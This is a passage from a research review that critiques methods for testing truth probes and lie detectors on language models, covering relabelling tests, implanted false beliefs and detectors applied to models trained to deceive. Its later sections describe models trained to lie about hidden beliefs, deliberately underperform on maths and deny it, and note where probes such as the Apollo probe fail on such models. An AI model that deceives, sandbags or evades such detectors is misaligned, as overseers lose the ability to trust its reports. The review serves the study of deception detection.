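All three columns come from the same text. If the activation only records that text, a new probe should learn to execute it under the new meanings about as well as the first probe did under the old ones, so the semantic content should stay the same. If the activation holds the robot's actual state, the new probe has to convert (1, 1) and east into the state under the new meanings, and it should be less accurate. Accuracy should fall less for the flip version, because its path mirrors the original unless an obstacle gets in the way. The adversarial path has no such simple relation to the original.

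At the end of training, the scores for the state after the current instruction were as follows. The drops come from unrounded scores.

| Probe | Original | Flip | Drop (R², *p*) | Adversarial | Drop (R², *p*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2 | 57.3 | 5.9 (0.87, < 0.001) | 53.1 | 10.1 (0.72, 0.004) |
| One hidden layer | 79.1 | 76.7 | 2.3 (0.61, 0.012) | 66.7 | 12.4 (0.77, 0.002) |
| Two hidden layers | 82.3 | 80.6 | 1.7 (0.63, 0.011) | 76.1 | 6.2 (0.25, 0.169) |

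Every probe does worse with the new meanings, and performance drops more with the adversarial version than with the flip version, as the state hypothesis predicts. Jin and Rinard therefore reject the idea that the activations contain only a syntactic record.

Jin and Rinard measured the drop at about ten snapshots from the second half of training and regressed it on the share of programs the model got right at the time. The *p*-values test this relationship, not whether a drop differs from zero. A high R² means that the drop grew as the model got better at programming. This fits their explanation, but the snapshots all come from one training run. Two quantities that both rise during a run will usually correlate even if they have little to do with each other, so the *p*-values probably overstate the evidence.

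The model's behavior early in training supports the method. About a fifth of the way through, it wrote nine pickMarker instructions regardless of the grids. The probes scored well then because there was so little to predict. They scored equally well under the flip meanings, so the comparison provided no evidence that the model represented program meaning.

The scores on the new meanings are also high in absolute terms. For the state two instructions earlier, the network with two hidden layers scored 85.4% on the original meanings and 83.1% on the adversarial ones. Someone who tested only the adversarial labels could have taken 83.1% as proof that the model represented those meanings, even though it was never trained on them.

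### How fair is the comparison?

The relabelling supports Jin and Rinard's conclusion only if the old and new rules are equally easy to work out from the text. There are two reasons to doubt this, and Jin and Rinard raise neither as an objection to their method.

The prompt includes the final grids, which show where the robot ends up under the original meanings. At the end of a correct program, a probe could get the robot's position by comparing two grids in the prompt, without executing the program. It can't do this for the flip labels, because no grid shows where the robot ends up under the flipped meanings. Probe accuracy could therefore drop on the flip labels even if the model stored only text.

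In a further experiment, Jin and Rinard replaced the final grids with empty ones and had the model process programs it had not chosen itself. The flip drop shrank to only 0.4 points for the linear probe and 0.1 and 0.2 for the two networks, and only the linear probe's drop still rose significantly with the model's accuracy. Jin and Rinard point out that flip is a very demanding baseline, since a probe can often get the flipped state by reflecting the original one, and that these prompts look nothing like the training data. Both are good reasons to expect a smaller drop, but without the final grids, the flip comparison still provides little evidence against a syntactic record.

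The adversarial drop remained, at 7.0, 12.2 and 12.5 points, but the difficulty of the rules complicates its interpretation. Under the original meanings, two of the five instructions turn the robot, one moves it, and the two marker instructions change nothing that the probe predicts. Under the adversarial meanings, four of the five turn it. If the instructions are about equally common, a probe that executes a list of them has to track twice as many turns. With the final grids hidden, the linear probe's accuracy for the state after two instructions fell by 25 points for the robot's direction, 4 for its position and 1 for obstacles. The larger drop for direction could mean that the model represents the original direction, or just that the new direction is harder to work out.

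Swapping the meanings of move and pickMarker could separate these explanations. The new rules would still have one instruction that moves the robot, two that turn it and two that do neither, but the robot would follow a very different path from the original.

Jin and Rinard also tested whether the model could be recalling states from its training data. All the training programs have at least six instructions, so the model never saw the grid that results from only one to five. For these unseen states, the network with two hidden layers still got the direction right 87% to 89% of the time. The linear probe got the position after one instruction right 85% of the time, but only `move` changes the robot's position, so if the five instructions are equally common, guessing that it hasn't moved is right at least 80% of the time.

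The experiment is good evidence that some of the semantic content comes from the model, but it doesn't give a reliable estimate of how much. As a test of specificity, it is close to the strict form of targeted label corruption. Its weak point is that the new labels may not follow from the text as easily as the old ones.

### True, false and neither

Reversing every truth label is uninformative, because a linear probe trained on the reversed labels points in the opposite direction and is exactly as accurate. A more useful systematic relabelling needs statements whose place on the truth scale is open to question, so researchers have used statements that are neither true nor false.

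Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, define the three labels relative to what a model has learned. A statement is true for the model if the model's knowledge supports it enough, false if that knowledge supports its negation enough, and neither if both lack enough support. A probe with only two labels has to classify every statement as true or false, including those that are neither.

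Developers rarely disclose all of a model's training data, so it is hard to know what the model has not learned. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad therefore invented names. They broke real names into overlapping groups of two or three letters, counted how often one group follows another, and generated new names with the same letter patterns. They discarded any name that turned up in databases or web searches and combined the rest into statements such as "The city of Staakess is located in Soldovadago". They did the same for medicines and the diseases they treat, and for definitions of words. All three sets also contain true and false statements that use real names and words, some with "not" and some without.

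Their probe is sAwMIL (sparse-aware multiple-instance learning). Many truth probes read only the last token of a sentence, but sAwMIL reads all of them, on the view that researchers don't know in advance which ones carry the signal. For example, "The city of Riga is in Latvia" isn't true or false until "Latvia", so most of its tokens should carry no signal.

The method first trains a linear classifier to separate sentences with a given label from all the others, assuming that at least one token in each positive sentence indicates the label. It then selects the highest-scoring tokens in the positive sentences, keeps only those in the part that settles the truth of the statement, and treats all other tokens as negative examples. Finally, it trains an ordinary linear classifier on these tokens. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad do this once each for true, false and neither, and convert the three scores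 into probabilities. A calibration step called conformal prediction then turns these into a set of possible labels that includes the right one with a chosen probability. The answer is confident if the set contains one label and uncertain if it contains several.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad compared sAwMIL with older probes on 16 open models. The older probes were trained only on true and false statements. The researchers counted a statement as neither when the calibration step didn't settle on one label, but these probes still often labeled invented statements true or false with high confidence. sAwMIL also transferred better between subjects, for example from cities to medicines.

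The directions for true and false were not opposites. Their effective rank, which measures how many independent directions they span, was 1.93 out of a possible 2 for sAwMIL, whereas opposites would have an effective rank of 1. When Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad pushed the model's activation along sAwMIL's direction for true, the probability of the correct answer changed more than that of a random answer of the same length. The standardised difference was 0.439, compared with 0.155 for a difference-in-means probe. An earlier probe, TTPD, reached 0.411 despite transferring poorly, so a direction that affects the output isn't necessarily a good detector of truth.

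These results show that two labels are too few, but they don't show that the third direction tracks the absence of a truth value. Every invented statement contains unfamiliar names, so a probe could separate these statements from the others by the names alone. "Staakess is a word with eight letters" would be a useful test, because it is true even though the name is unfamiliar. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad say that researchers should check whether their invented statements capture how models represent the unknown.

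### Counting invented and fictional statements as true

*Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) turns the three-way data into a relabelling test called P-StaT. It tests whether a truth probe remains stable when the definition of "true" is widened to include statements that are neither true nor false. The idea comes from the philosopher Hannes Leitgeb, who holds that rational beliefs should remain stable under small changes in evidence. The current version of the study covers 21 models and the same three subjects (cities, medicines and word definitions).

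Dies and colleagues added fictional statements, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean". Models were probably trained on text about Bikini Bottom, the home of the cartoon character SpongeBob, so fictional statements are familiar to them, unlike invented ones. To check this, Dies and colleagues measured the average probability a model gives to the tokens that complete a statement, such as the name of the country. In the city data, the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B gave these tokens an average probability of 0.236 in true statements, 0.229 in false ones and 0.167 in fictional ones, but only about 0.02 in invented ones.

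Average likelihood barely separates true statements from false ones here, probably because about half of the statements are negated, and negation reverses the link between truth and likelihood. However, average likelihood easily separates real names from invented ones.

Dies and colleagues first trained a baseline probe to separate true statements from everything else. They then changed the labels of one group at a time and retrained sAwMIL on the same activations.

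| Condition | Labelled true | Labelled not true |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | True | False, invented, fictional, noise |
| Invented | True, invented | False, fictional, noise |
| Fictional | True, fictional | False, invented, noise |
| Fictional truths | True, fictional and correct within the story | False, invented, other fictional, noise |
| Noise | True, noise | False, invented, fictional |

For example, "Smallville is located in Kansas" is correct within the story, whereas placing it in Virginia is not. The noise consists of random vectors with the same average and spread as real activations, and it serves as a check on how much relabelling matters when the relabelled examples have no meaning.

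Let *B* be the set of true statements that the baseline probe classifies as true, and *B*′ the set that the retrained probe classifies as true. A retraction is a statement in *B* that is missing from *B*′. The retraction rate is

|*B* \ *B*′| / |*B*|,

the share of correctly accepted truths that the probe gives up after relabelling.

For instance, when Dies and colleagues relabelled one set of invented cities, 12,294 classifications of true statements across all 21 models stayed "true" and 97 changed to "not true". The baseline probes had therefore classified these statements as "true" 12,391 times, so the retraction rate is 97/12,391, or about 0.008.

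The median rate across models stays below 0.02 for cities, 0.04 for medicines and 0.08 for word definitions. The following rates pool counts from all models, so they can differ slightly from the medians. There are two sets of invented statements.

| Relabelled as true | Cities | Medicines | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented | 0.008 and 0.009 | 0.030 and 0.031 | 0.051 and 0.057 |
| Fictional | 0.022 | 0.019 | 0.051 |
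| Fictional truths | 0.018 | 0.020 | 0.049 |
| Noise | 0.019 | 0.031 | 0.048 |

Dies and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar content tends to disturb a model's beliefs more than familiar content does, but the probe results support this only for medicines. For word definitions the retraction rates are almost the same, and for cities the familiar, fictional statements cause more than twice as many retractions as the unfamiliar, invented ones.

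They also tested the models by prompting, with a set of beliefs in the prompt that they varied in a similar way, and retraction rates were then often above 0.5. The prompting test gives the model new text, which can change its activations, while the probe test keeps the activations the same and changes only the classifier. The difference in results therefore doesn't show that a model's inner beliefs are more stable than its answers. To compare the two, one would have to apply the baseline probe to the activations that the new prompts produce.

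### Why low retraction is weak evidence of specificity

The geometry of linear classifiers gives a reason not to treat a low rate as evidence that a probe detects truth specifically, even when the probe gives up only 2% of the truths it had accepted. This argument does not come from Dies and colleagues, whose claim is limited to how stably a model represents truth.

Suppose that activations vary along two perpendicular directions, one for truth and one for unfamiliarity. True statements lie at (1, 0), false ones at (−1, 0) and invented ones at (0, 1). Writing *t* for the first coordinate and *u* for the second, a baseline probe could have the score

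*s* = *t* − *u*,

which gives true statements 1 and both other groups −1. After relabelling, the score

*s*′ = *t* + *u*

gives true and invented statements 1 and false ones −1. Invented statements have changed sides, while every true and false statement keeps exactly the score it had. The retraction rate is 0, even though the probe's direction has turned by 90 degrees.

Now suppose the first coordinate instead represents a nuisance, such as a confident tone that accompanies 90% of the true statements and 10% of the false ones. The score *s* accepts the 90% of true statements with that tone, and *s*′ accepts the same ones after relabelling. The retraction rate is again 0, so a probe that reads tone passes as easily as one that reads truth.

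This works because the centres of the three groups don't lie on one line. A linear score with a constant can therefore take any three values at the three centres, so it can put each centre on the side that matches its group's label. Each additional independent direction allows one more group. Real activations have thousands of dimensions and P-StaT has only a handful of groups, so there are usually enough directions. Real groups also spread out around their centres, so a few statements near the boundary still change sides.

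The statements that do change sides look like such borderline cases. Dies and colleagues grouped the retracted statements and had Claude Sonnet 4 describe what they had in common. The city statements included ambiguous names, such as Lima, which is also a city in Ohio. The medical ones included nearly correct treatments, and in 19 models the retracted definitions involved rare or archaic words.

Relabelling would force retractions if the false statements lay between the true ones and the invented ones. For example, if true statements sit at 1, false ones at −1 and invented ones at −2 on a single line, and the probe has no other direction to use, no threshold can accept the true and invented statements while rejecting the false ones. A high retraction rate can therefore show that the relabelled group is hard to separate from the rest, but a low rate provides very little information about what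 separates true from false.

The noise condition supports the same conclusion. Labelling random vectors as true causes about as many retractions as labelling real sentences as true (0.019 against 0.008 to 0.022 for cities, and 0.048 against 0.049 to 0.057 for words). If retraction were low because of how the model represents the meaning of the relabelled sentences, meaningless vectors should give a different result. A simpler explanation is that the probe fits whichever group is labelled true, and each retraining shifts a few borderline cases.

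The choice of probe affects the result far more than the choice of statements does. When Dies and colleagues repeated the test with a difference-in-means probe, relabelling noise as true produced pooled retraction rates of 0.40 for cities, 0.54 for medicines and 0.79 for words. They attribute these rates to the probe's reliance on averages, not to instability in the models. That is reasonable, but if the same models give 0.40 for cities with this probe and 0.019 with sAwMIL, the low figure can't be credited to the models alone. sAwMIL ignores most examples far from its boundary, so it is less sensitive to a new group elsewhere in the space.

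The result also depends on details of the data and procedure. In the first version of the study, which used 16 models, relabelling invented word definitions led to 3,233 retractions out of 6,915, a rate of 0.47, compared with about 0.05 in the current version. The first version had 3,500 invented definitions and 2,469 true ones, so most of the examples labelled true after relabelling were invented. This imbalance may have contributed to the high rate.

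Both *B* and *B*′ contain only statements that are actually true, so false statements don't affect the retraction rate. A retrained probe that called every sentence true would have a retraction rate of 0 but would be useless as a lie detector. At the least, one would also want to report how many false statements the probe newly accepts.

P-StaT also departs from the strict definition of targeted label corruption. It leaves the label of every true and false statement alone and relabels the statements with invented names, so that all of them count as true, where none did at baseline. This breaks the label's link to familiarity, which is a nuisance, and keeps its link to truth. A specificity test of this kind should instead break the link to truth and keep the link to familiarity.

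A closer counterpart to Jin and Rinard's experiment would label statements as if the word "not" had no meaning. "The city of Surat is not located in India" would then count as true, because Surat is in India, and the labels would record only whether the city and the country belong together. Suppose an activation stored only two separate facts, whether the pair is correct and whether the sentence contains "not". A linear probe could learn the new labels perfectly from the first fact, but it could not learn the original ones, because truth depends on the combination of the two facts and no weighted sum of them gives the right answer in all four cases. A linear probe that did well on the original labels would therefore have to be reading more than these two separate facts.

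## Truth probes after the model has been taught something false

Researchers can also leave the labels unchanged and train the model to give false answers about certain facts, or in certain contexts. They then apply a truth probe to sentences about those facts and to sentences about facts the training didn't cover.

Teaching a model something false helps because ordinary data rarely separates what the model believes from what is true. *How well do truth probes generalise?* compares about 1,500 probes on Llama-2-13b-chat and warns that training on labels encourages a probe to predict what people would call correct, which may differ from what the model believes. By its check on TruthfulQA, a set of questions with likely-sounding wrong answers such as common misconceptions, 94.6% of the probes that transferred well between datasets measured more than likelihood. But when a probe fails on a misconception,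 either the probe reads likelihood or the model holds the misconception. Researchers who install a false belief have a better idea of which answer to expect.

### What the score should do

Suppose a developer trains a model to believe that cakes bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. "Believe" here means that the model relies on the claim across many tasks and doesn't just repeat it when asked directly. Before this training, a truth probe scores the 350°F sentence above the 450°F one.

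A belief probe should then reverse the order, while a probe for real-world truth should keep it. The truth probe can do this only if the activations still carry the old fact in some form. A plausibility probe, which reads how likely the model finds the sentence in its context, should also reverse the order, so a reversal doesn't show whether a probe reads belief or plausibility.

Another kind of training does separate the likely answer from the model's belief. It teaches the model to answer falsely in one context, which makes the false answer likely there without changing the belief.

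| What the probe reads | Model comes to believe the falsehood | Model knows better but answers falsely |
|---|---|---|
| The model's belief | Order reverses | Order stays |
| Real-world truth | Order stays | Order stays |
| Plausibility | Order reverses | Order reverses |

In all six cases, scores on untouched facts should not change. Each of the three kinds of probe produces a different pattern across the two columns, so running both experiments can tell them apart. But this requires evidence, independent of the probe, about what the model believes after the training.

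Negated sentences might distinguish a belief probe from a plausibility probe without a second model. After "Bakers do not usually bake cakes at", the retrained model would probably rate 450°F as the most likely ending, as with the negated sentences about cities. But the model now treats the completed sentence as false, so a belief probe should score it low and a plausibility probe should score it high.

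### Wrong answers for one character

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) built an early version of the second design in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*. They trained 96 "quirky" models on 12 datasets to make systematic errors when the name Bob appears in the prompt and to answer correctly when Alice's name appears instead. Because each model gives both kinds of answer, Alice's contexts serve as a control for Bob's.

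They trained probes in Alice's contexts, where the true answer is also the model's answer, so a probe could learn to read either one. They then applied the probes in Bob's contexts, where the two answers differ.

The best probing method recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between truthful and untruthful contexts. On questions harder than those in the probe's training data, it recovered 75%, reaching an AUROC of 0.79 where the gap ran from 0.53 to 0.87. Whether a probe reads the truth or the model's output can depend on the layer. Later layers sometimes followed the output instead of the truth, which is unsurprising because the last layers prepare the next token.

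These are good results, but a probe that partly tracks the model's output can also get a high share of the gap. An AUROC near 0.5 at the bottom of the gap suggests that the model's answers in Bob's contexts are roughly unrelated to the truth, not opposite to it. Let *T* be 1 for a correct statement and *O* be 1 for a statement that the model would endorse, and suppose that the two are independent and each is 1 half of the time. A probe with the score *T* + *O* gives correct statements 1 or 2 and incorrect ones 0 or 1. A random correct statement then outranks a random incorrect one in three of four equally likely cases and ties in the fourth, so the AUROC is 0.875. This probe gets 75% of the way from 0.5 to 1 even though it gives the output as much weight as the truth. Results on only the statements that the model gets wrong would be more informative, because the same probe scores all of those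 statements 1 and its AUROC drops to 0.5.

The experiment also can't separate belief from real-world truth. The quirky models are trained to answer correctly for Alice, so they presumably still encode the right answers.

### Facts implanted through synthetic documents

The first column of the table requires a model whose belief has actually changed. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to produce one with synthetic document finetuning. For each false fact, they had a language model write 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, as if the claim were true. They mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web documents and trained Llama 3.3 70B on the mixture, usually with one false fact per model.

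The standard truth probe was trained on the edited model's activations for 200 true and false statements about what kind of thing something is, such as a company or a plant. The training data therefore reflected the edit but included no labels for the implanted fact. The test used pairs of statements made from multiple-choice questions about the fact, one with the true answer and one with the implanted answer. A reversal meant that the probe classified the implanted answer as true and the true answer as false.

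Slocum and colleagues used a second, adversarial probe to look for a difference between implanted falsehoods and genuine knowledge. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in one smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and included another 20 facts that they left untouched. They trained each probe on 59 of the 60 facts and tested it on the remaining one.

| Type of false fact | Example | Standard probe | Adversarial probe |
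|---|---|---|---|
| After the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in 2025 | High rate of reversal | Missed all of them |
| Recent, but within the training data | Dustin Johnson turned down LIV Golf in 2022 | High rate of reversal | Missed 3 of 5 |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane | High rate of reversal | Detected them |
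| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Lower for the most egregious | Detected them |

On most facts, the standard probe classified the taught falsehood as true and the old fact as false, so it was not reading real-world truth, although it still worked on other simple statements. The remaining explanations are that it read the model's belief or the statement's plausibility. Multiple-choice questions don't separate these two, because the statement ends in the letter of an answer, and the letter the model thinks is right is also the one it is most likely to write.

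Slocum and colleagues also put the false fact in a persuasive system prompt for the original model, without further training, and the standard probe again reversed at a high rate. But when they told the models to question what they had learned, the prompted model often dropped the claim, while the trained models mostly kept it. A reversed score is therefore not evidence of a lasting belief. Telling the model that it had been trained on false information also reduced reversals more in the prompted model than in the trained one. The probe may read a belief that the prompt changes temporarily, or it may just follow what the model is ready to say.

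This seems to conflict with the quirky models, where probes still tracked the truth when the output was wrong. One difference is that a persuasive prompt, unlike Bob's name, gives the model reasons to accept the claim. The studies also used different models and probes, so combining their results isn't enough to conclude that truth probes read belief.

Slocum and colleagues use the probe as one of three measures of how deeply a model believes a fact, so a test of the probe has to leave that measure out to avoid circularity. The other two measures are behavioural. One gives the model related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget after training on the cake claim. In the other, a second model argues against the claim over several turns. The trained models did well on both measures except with some egregious facts, which is evidence, independent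 of the probe, that training implanted many of the facts.

### Why claims against basic knowledge stood out

One explanation for the results on the egregious facts is that the model never fully accepted them. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that contained it. A basic fact also has many consequences that the model learned in its original training, and 40,000 documents are unlikely to overwrite them all.

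But the adversarial probe could have detected traces of the training instead of truth. Slocum and colleagues implanted the 20 true facts to guard against this. Without them, a claim's presence in the recent synthetic documents would predict that it was false, and a probe could rely on that. When they trained the probe without the true implants, it detected more of the recent false facts from within the training data, though it still largely missed two of the five. So synthetic documents leave traces that a probe can use, and including the true implants made the test stricter.

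The adversarial probe still picks up some properties other than truth. Slocum and colleagues compared a difference-in-means version of it with the features of a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into more interpretable parts. Some of the features most closely aligned with the probe fired on false geography and conspiracy theories, as one would hope. Another fired on hypothetical scenarios, such as a snail crawling around the moon, and pointed towards "false". Two more fired on normal or cautious things and pointed towards "true".

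The last two probably reflect the writing style of the documents, which use words of surprise much more often than ordinary web text does. Slocum and colleagues therefore warn that a detectable difference need not mean that the model disbelieves the fact. The problem may be worst for the egregious facts, because a writer presenting an absurd claim as true will probably call it surprising more often. If so, part of the contrast between plausible and implausible facts comes from style. Implanting true facts with documents that use words of surprise just as often would show how large that part is.

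### Checking the belief before testing the detector

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that confirming that a model holds an implanted belief is about as hard as confirming that it holds any other, because researchers have to use the same methods. The model may be playing a role when it states the belief, or it may hold the belief only in some contexts.

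Lie detection faces the same difficulty. A model trained to call the sky green is lying only if it still believes otherwise. It might have come to believe the claim, or it might have learned to repeat it without believing anything about it. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) surveyed seven families of open models that researchers had trained to deceive, and found limited evidence that these models held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. Earlier results on such models are therefore hard to interpret, whether the detector succeeded or failed.

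Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models, all based on Qwen 3.5 27B or Qwen 3.6 27B. Some assume the user is a woman, or a man, but deny knowing the user's gender. Others deliberately do badly on maths questions in English, or invent citations on AI safety, and deny doing so. The models state the hidden belief in their written reasoning but contradict it in their answers. Cooney and colleagues discarded any response whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the belief.

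The models might only have been imitating such reasoning, since the researchers had trained them on it. So the researchers also tested the gender and maths models on new tasks where the belief matters but the question doesn't ask about it. For example, to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, a model has to choose between "allé" for a man and "allée" for a woman. The models based on Qwen 3.5 showed the trained assumption in 60% of such cases and those based on Qwen 3.6 in 78%. An earlier model that was supposed to assume a female user assumed a male one 23% of the time. On 94% of new problems, the maths models reasoned about underperforming.

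The test questions control well for wording. Half of the questions for the gender models ask about gender, and the other half ask about things like age or hair colour. "I don't know your gender" is a lie, while the almost identical "I don't know your hair colour" is honest.

Three detectors did much worse on these models than on the same base models prompted to lie. The figures are medians, and balanced accuracy is averaged over lies and honest answers.

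| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe, trained on honest and deceptive system prompts | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe, applied to the answer to a follow-up question | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Classifier based on answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

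An Apollo probe with a balanced accuracy of 0.52, close to chance, still ranks many lies above honest answers, as its AUROC of 0.75 shows. Cooney and colleagues set the threshold so that the detector would flag 1% of ordinary responses, and that threshold evidently works poorly for the trained models. The probe does lose signal, but less than balanced accuracy alone suggests.

To test whether training caused all three failures, they gave untrained models the system prompts behind the gender models. The Apollo probe and the unrelated-questions classifier still had near-chance balanced accuracy, so they fail on this kind of lie even without training. The Did-You-Lie probe kept a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on the prompted models, which makes training a likelier cause of its decline.

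A language model that read the written reasoning did best, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. Cooney and colleagues attribute part of this to having kept only responses in which the reasoning revealed the belief. The test leaves out lies that no available method can detect, because researchers need some method of detecting a lie to prove that a model is lying. The models also come from only two closely related base models, and Cooney and colleagues did not run the new-task check on the other types.

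### Keeping the rest of the model intact

Training on one narrow subject changes more than the chosen belief. In a simpler version of Slocum and colleagues' procedure, a model trained on a false claim about the drug Relyvrio mentioned the drug when asked how regulators assess treatments for rare neurological diseases. Even on unrelated web text, the average change that training caused in the model's activations revealed the implanted subject. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found that using fewer documents or mixing in more unrelated text weakens this bias, but also affects how strongly the model endorses the false fact. Slocum and colleagues normally added web text to reduce the bias, but left it out of the adversarial experiment to save computing time, so traces of training may have been unusually strong there.

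Such a shift can mislead someone who looks only at a probe's classifications. If the training adds the same vector *d* to every activation, the score becomes

*s*(*x* + *d*) = *s*(*x*) + *w* · *d*.

If every score moves by the same amount, AUROC doesn't change, but many statements may cross the threshold, including statements about untouched facts. A shift that affects only sentences about cakes won't show up in the scores for untouched facts, but it still cancels out when one subtracts the score of the 350°F sentence from that of the 450°F sentence. So it is better to report the difference within each pair alongside the results on untouched facts.

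The same test should be run on the unedited model. Slocum and colleagues' false versions of recent events often seemed plausible before any training because the real events had been surprising. A probe that scores the false version as more likely to be true after training may have done so before training too. When they presented the statements as chat replies instead of multiple-choice answers, the probe showed a high rate of apparent belief in the false facts even on the unedited model, so a high rate after training in that format is little evidence that the training caused it.

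Neither check controls for mere exposure to the false claim. That requires a control model that has seen the claim equally often without coming to believe it. Slocum and colleagues found a way to make one by training on chats with a system prompt that called the facts false and told the model to pretend they were true. Once they removed the prompt, the model no longer endorsed the facts. Warnings that the documents were false were not enough, because they weakened belief only in the egregious facts.

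Results from this control model could also fill in the second column of the table. With the system prompt in place, the model gives the false answer but presumably still represents the true one as correct. A probe that reads belief should therefore still rank the 350°F sentence above the false one in the pretending model, and reverse that order in the model trained on documents. Unlike the existing experiments, this comparison would use the same fact, base model and probe training method for both.

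## Lie detectors when truth conflicts with likelihood, persona and compliance

Testing a probe on sentences in which truth conflicts with something else it might be reading takes less compute than retraining the model, because neither the model nor the probe has to change. An early test of this kind used only the word "not" to create the conflict.

### Negated statements

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt a truth probe proposed by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell, a small network trained on activations for simple statements about subjects such as animals, cities and companies. On LLaMA 30B, probes trained on other subjects classified statements about scientific facts with 81% to 83% accuracy, depending on the layer. On negated versions, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to 37% to 41%, below the roughly 50% expected from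 guessing. When they added the original scientific statements and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data, accuracy on the negated scientific statements rose to only 53% to 60%.

They concluded that the probes had probably learned a property that coincides with truth only in data like the training set. A shorter version of their paper, *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*, lists candidates such as "true and contains no negation" and "true and commonly believed".

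A probe that simply couldn't handle negation should score about 50%, so 37% needs an explanation. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, found one that works for several models. Let τ be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let *p* be 1 for a plain statement and −1 for a negated one. They approximate the activation as

**m** + τ**g** + τ*p***q**,

where **m** is the average activation for the topic. The direction **g** points from false to true in both kinds of statement. The direction **q** points from false to true in plain statements but from true to false in negated ones. For a statement about a city, **q** in effect records whether the city and the country belong together, whatever "not" does to the sentence.

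In plain statements *p* is always 1, so a difference-in-means probe trained on them finds the direction **g** + **q**. On negated statements its score is, up to a constant,

τ(**g** + **q**) · (**g** − **q**) = τ(|**g**|² − |**q**|²).

If **q** is longer than **g**, the probe ranks negated statements in reverse. Training on equal numbers of plain and negated statements prevents this, because the **q** terms cancel and leave **g**. When Bürger and colleagues classified statements about a new topic by **q** alone, accuracy was good on plain statements but near zero on negated ones. Classifying by **g** worked for both.

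Tests can differ from the training data in ways other than negation. In *Is This Lie Detector Really Just a Lie Detector?*, Levy (2024) applied a lie detector for Mistral-7B to several kinds of ordinary request. It caught lies that the prompt had asked for and made-up answers to unanswerable questions, such as one about the ingredients of a "Grinmoss Potion". But it also flagged fiction, correct code and correct reasoning. In one subtraction problem, replacing "dollars" with the invented word "qubiots" was enough to trigger it. It also flagged the model's answer to "Do you like dogs?" when the answer was "No", but not when it was "Yes".

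Levy suggests that the detector responds whenever the model does something other than recall facts. Adding fiction labelled as honest to the training data stopped the false alarms on fiction, but not those on code and reasoning.

### Falsehoods told in character

Fiction also raises the question of whether a false statement is a lie when the model is playing a role. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) counts it as one, because a falsehood can harm the person who reads it whatever caused the model to write it. The paper defines a lie as a statement that contradicts the model's default belief, which is what the model consistently says as a helpful assistant with no incentive to lie. In some of its lie-detection scenarios, Anthropic similarly elicits the model's belief in a neutral context and then checks whether the model contradicts it under pressure.

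Von Klinski and colleagues wrote system prompts for 15 characters. Five are real-life types, such as a flat-earther and an astrologer. Five come from fictional worlds, such as a wizard from *Harry Potter*, and five hold outdated scientific views, such as a medieval physician. The prompts are short ("You are a staunch flat-earther.") and don't tell the model how to answer particular questions. Each character has roughly 100 yes/no questions on which its beliefs contradict the facts. Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B each answered all 1,486 questions twice, once as a helpful assistant and once in character, for a total of 8,916 responses.

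All the true answers in these data follow the assistant's prompt and all the false ones follow a character's prompt, so a probe could classify every answer correctly by recognising the prompt. Likelihood is also a confound, since the true answer was the more probable one in 83.1% of pairs on average.

In the shared-persona condition, von Klinski and colleagues therefore insert both the true and the false answer after the same character's prompt. The conspiracy theorist says in one example that the 1969 Moon landing was real and in the other that the government faked it, so the prompt no longer predicts the label. The true answer is out of character and the model would be unlikely to write it, so truth now conflicts with both compliance and likelihood.

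Style is still correlated with truth in this condition. The true answer about the Moon landing cites "overwhelming evidence and expert consensus", while the false one begins "It's obvious that". A probe that could distinguish an assistant's tone from a conspiracy theorist's would therefore do well. Training a classifier on the text of the answers alone would show how well style predicts truth.

### The earlier probes

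Von Klinski and colleagues tested eight probes from earlier work. All are linear, so the main difference between them is the training data.

The Marks/Bürger probe is trained on true and false statements about cities and Spanish words, with and without "not". It comes in two versions, which is why the results have nine rows for eight probes. The "Truth" version uses the statements as plain text, and the "Lie" version presents them as the model's replies to a user who asks for a fact.

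In representation engineering (RepE), Andy Zou and colleagues place the same true fact after an instruction to be honest and after an instruction to be untruthful, leave out the last few tokens, and find the direction in which the activations differ most. The training data contain no false statements, only different instructions. Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research used nearly the same data with logistic regression to train the Apollo probe that did badly on models trained to lie. They had reported that it caught at least 96% of deceptive responses with 1% false alarms, but Cooney and colleagues found an error in the code that sets the threshold, and correcting it lowered the figure to 73.2%. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also trained a role-play probe on short scenes in which a character has a reason either to tell the truth or to deceive someone.

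Cooney and colleagues' Did-You-Lie probe uses a follow-up question. A system prompt tells the model to be honest, to lie and then confess, or to lie and then stick to the lie. The user asks which country a city is in and then asks whether the model lied. The probe reads the activation at the model's "yes" or "no". After lying, the model may confess or deny it, so its answer alone doesn't show whether it lied.

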